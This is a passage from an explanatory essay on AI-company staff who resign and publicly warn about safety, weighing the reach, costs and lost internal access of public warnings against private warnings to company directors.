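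A general warning may also give listeners a false impression of a particular company. Someone who read only Coxon's first post could conclude that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. He said in a later interview that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety, but the interview probably reached far fewer people.

### What publicity gains and what it costs

Publicity is most useful when no single decision-maker can fix the problem. If every company races because it expects its rivals to, a private memo to one chief executive can achieve little, because slowing down alone might only put that company behind. A public warning reaches the rivals, their staff and lawmakers at once. It can also show employees that others share their fears, as happened when Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon's posts.

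A warning's reach is weak evidence of its quality. More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's announcement within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and in February 2026 the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, got about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether it is true or false.

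Dramatic language isn't enough to make a warning spread either. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" in a letter that reached about a hundredth as many people. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* described the letter as "painfully devoid of specifics". But people who resign have reasons to leave details out. Describing a particular failed test could identify colleagues and expose the writer to a lawsuit, whereas a sweeping statement about humanity's future reveals no trade secrets and is easy to repeat.

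A critic who resigns also loses access. Robinson can no longer read a draft safety report, notice that something is missing and insist on adding it. His knowledge of OpenAI's systems will soon be out of date. Anthropic probably lost less of this kind of scrutiny when Coxon left, because he was new there and did not work on safety. A critic who intends to resign anyway may do more good by sending the directors a written warning first. The directors may act on it and improve the company, and if they don't, the critic can later show that they knew.

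Managers may respond to public criticism by sharing less with their staff, as Facebook did. ContentGrip, a marketing publication, advises companies to identify employees who would publicly agree with a critic and talk with them before a crisis, without trying to silence them. But a company could use the same information to exclude those employees from sensitive meetings.

The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies on access to it. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report on Robinson did not connect the two events. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that outsiders needed to know what kind of information was involved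 to judge whether such damaging action was justified. Without that detail, researchers remaining at OpenAI can't tell whether the three leaked valuable secrets or did something closer to ordinary consultation, and they may become more cautious about both.

Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly and kept their jobs, so they avoided some of these consequences. This was possible partly because their message resembled what Anthropic's chief executive says about AI. An employee who publicly accused the chief executive of misleading the board could not expect the same tolerance.
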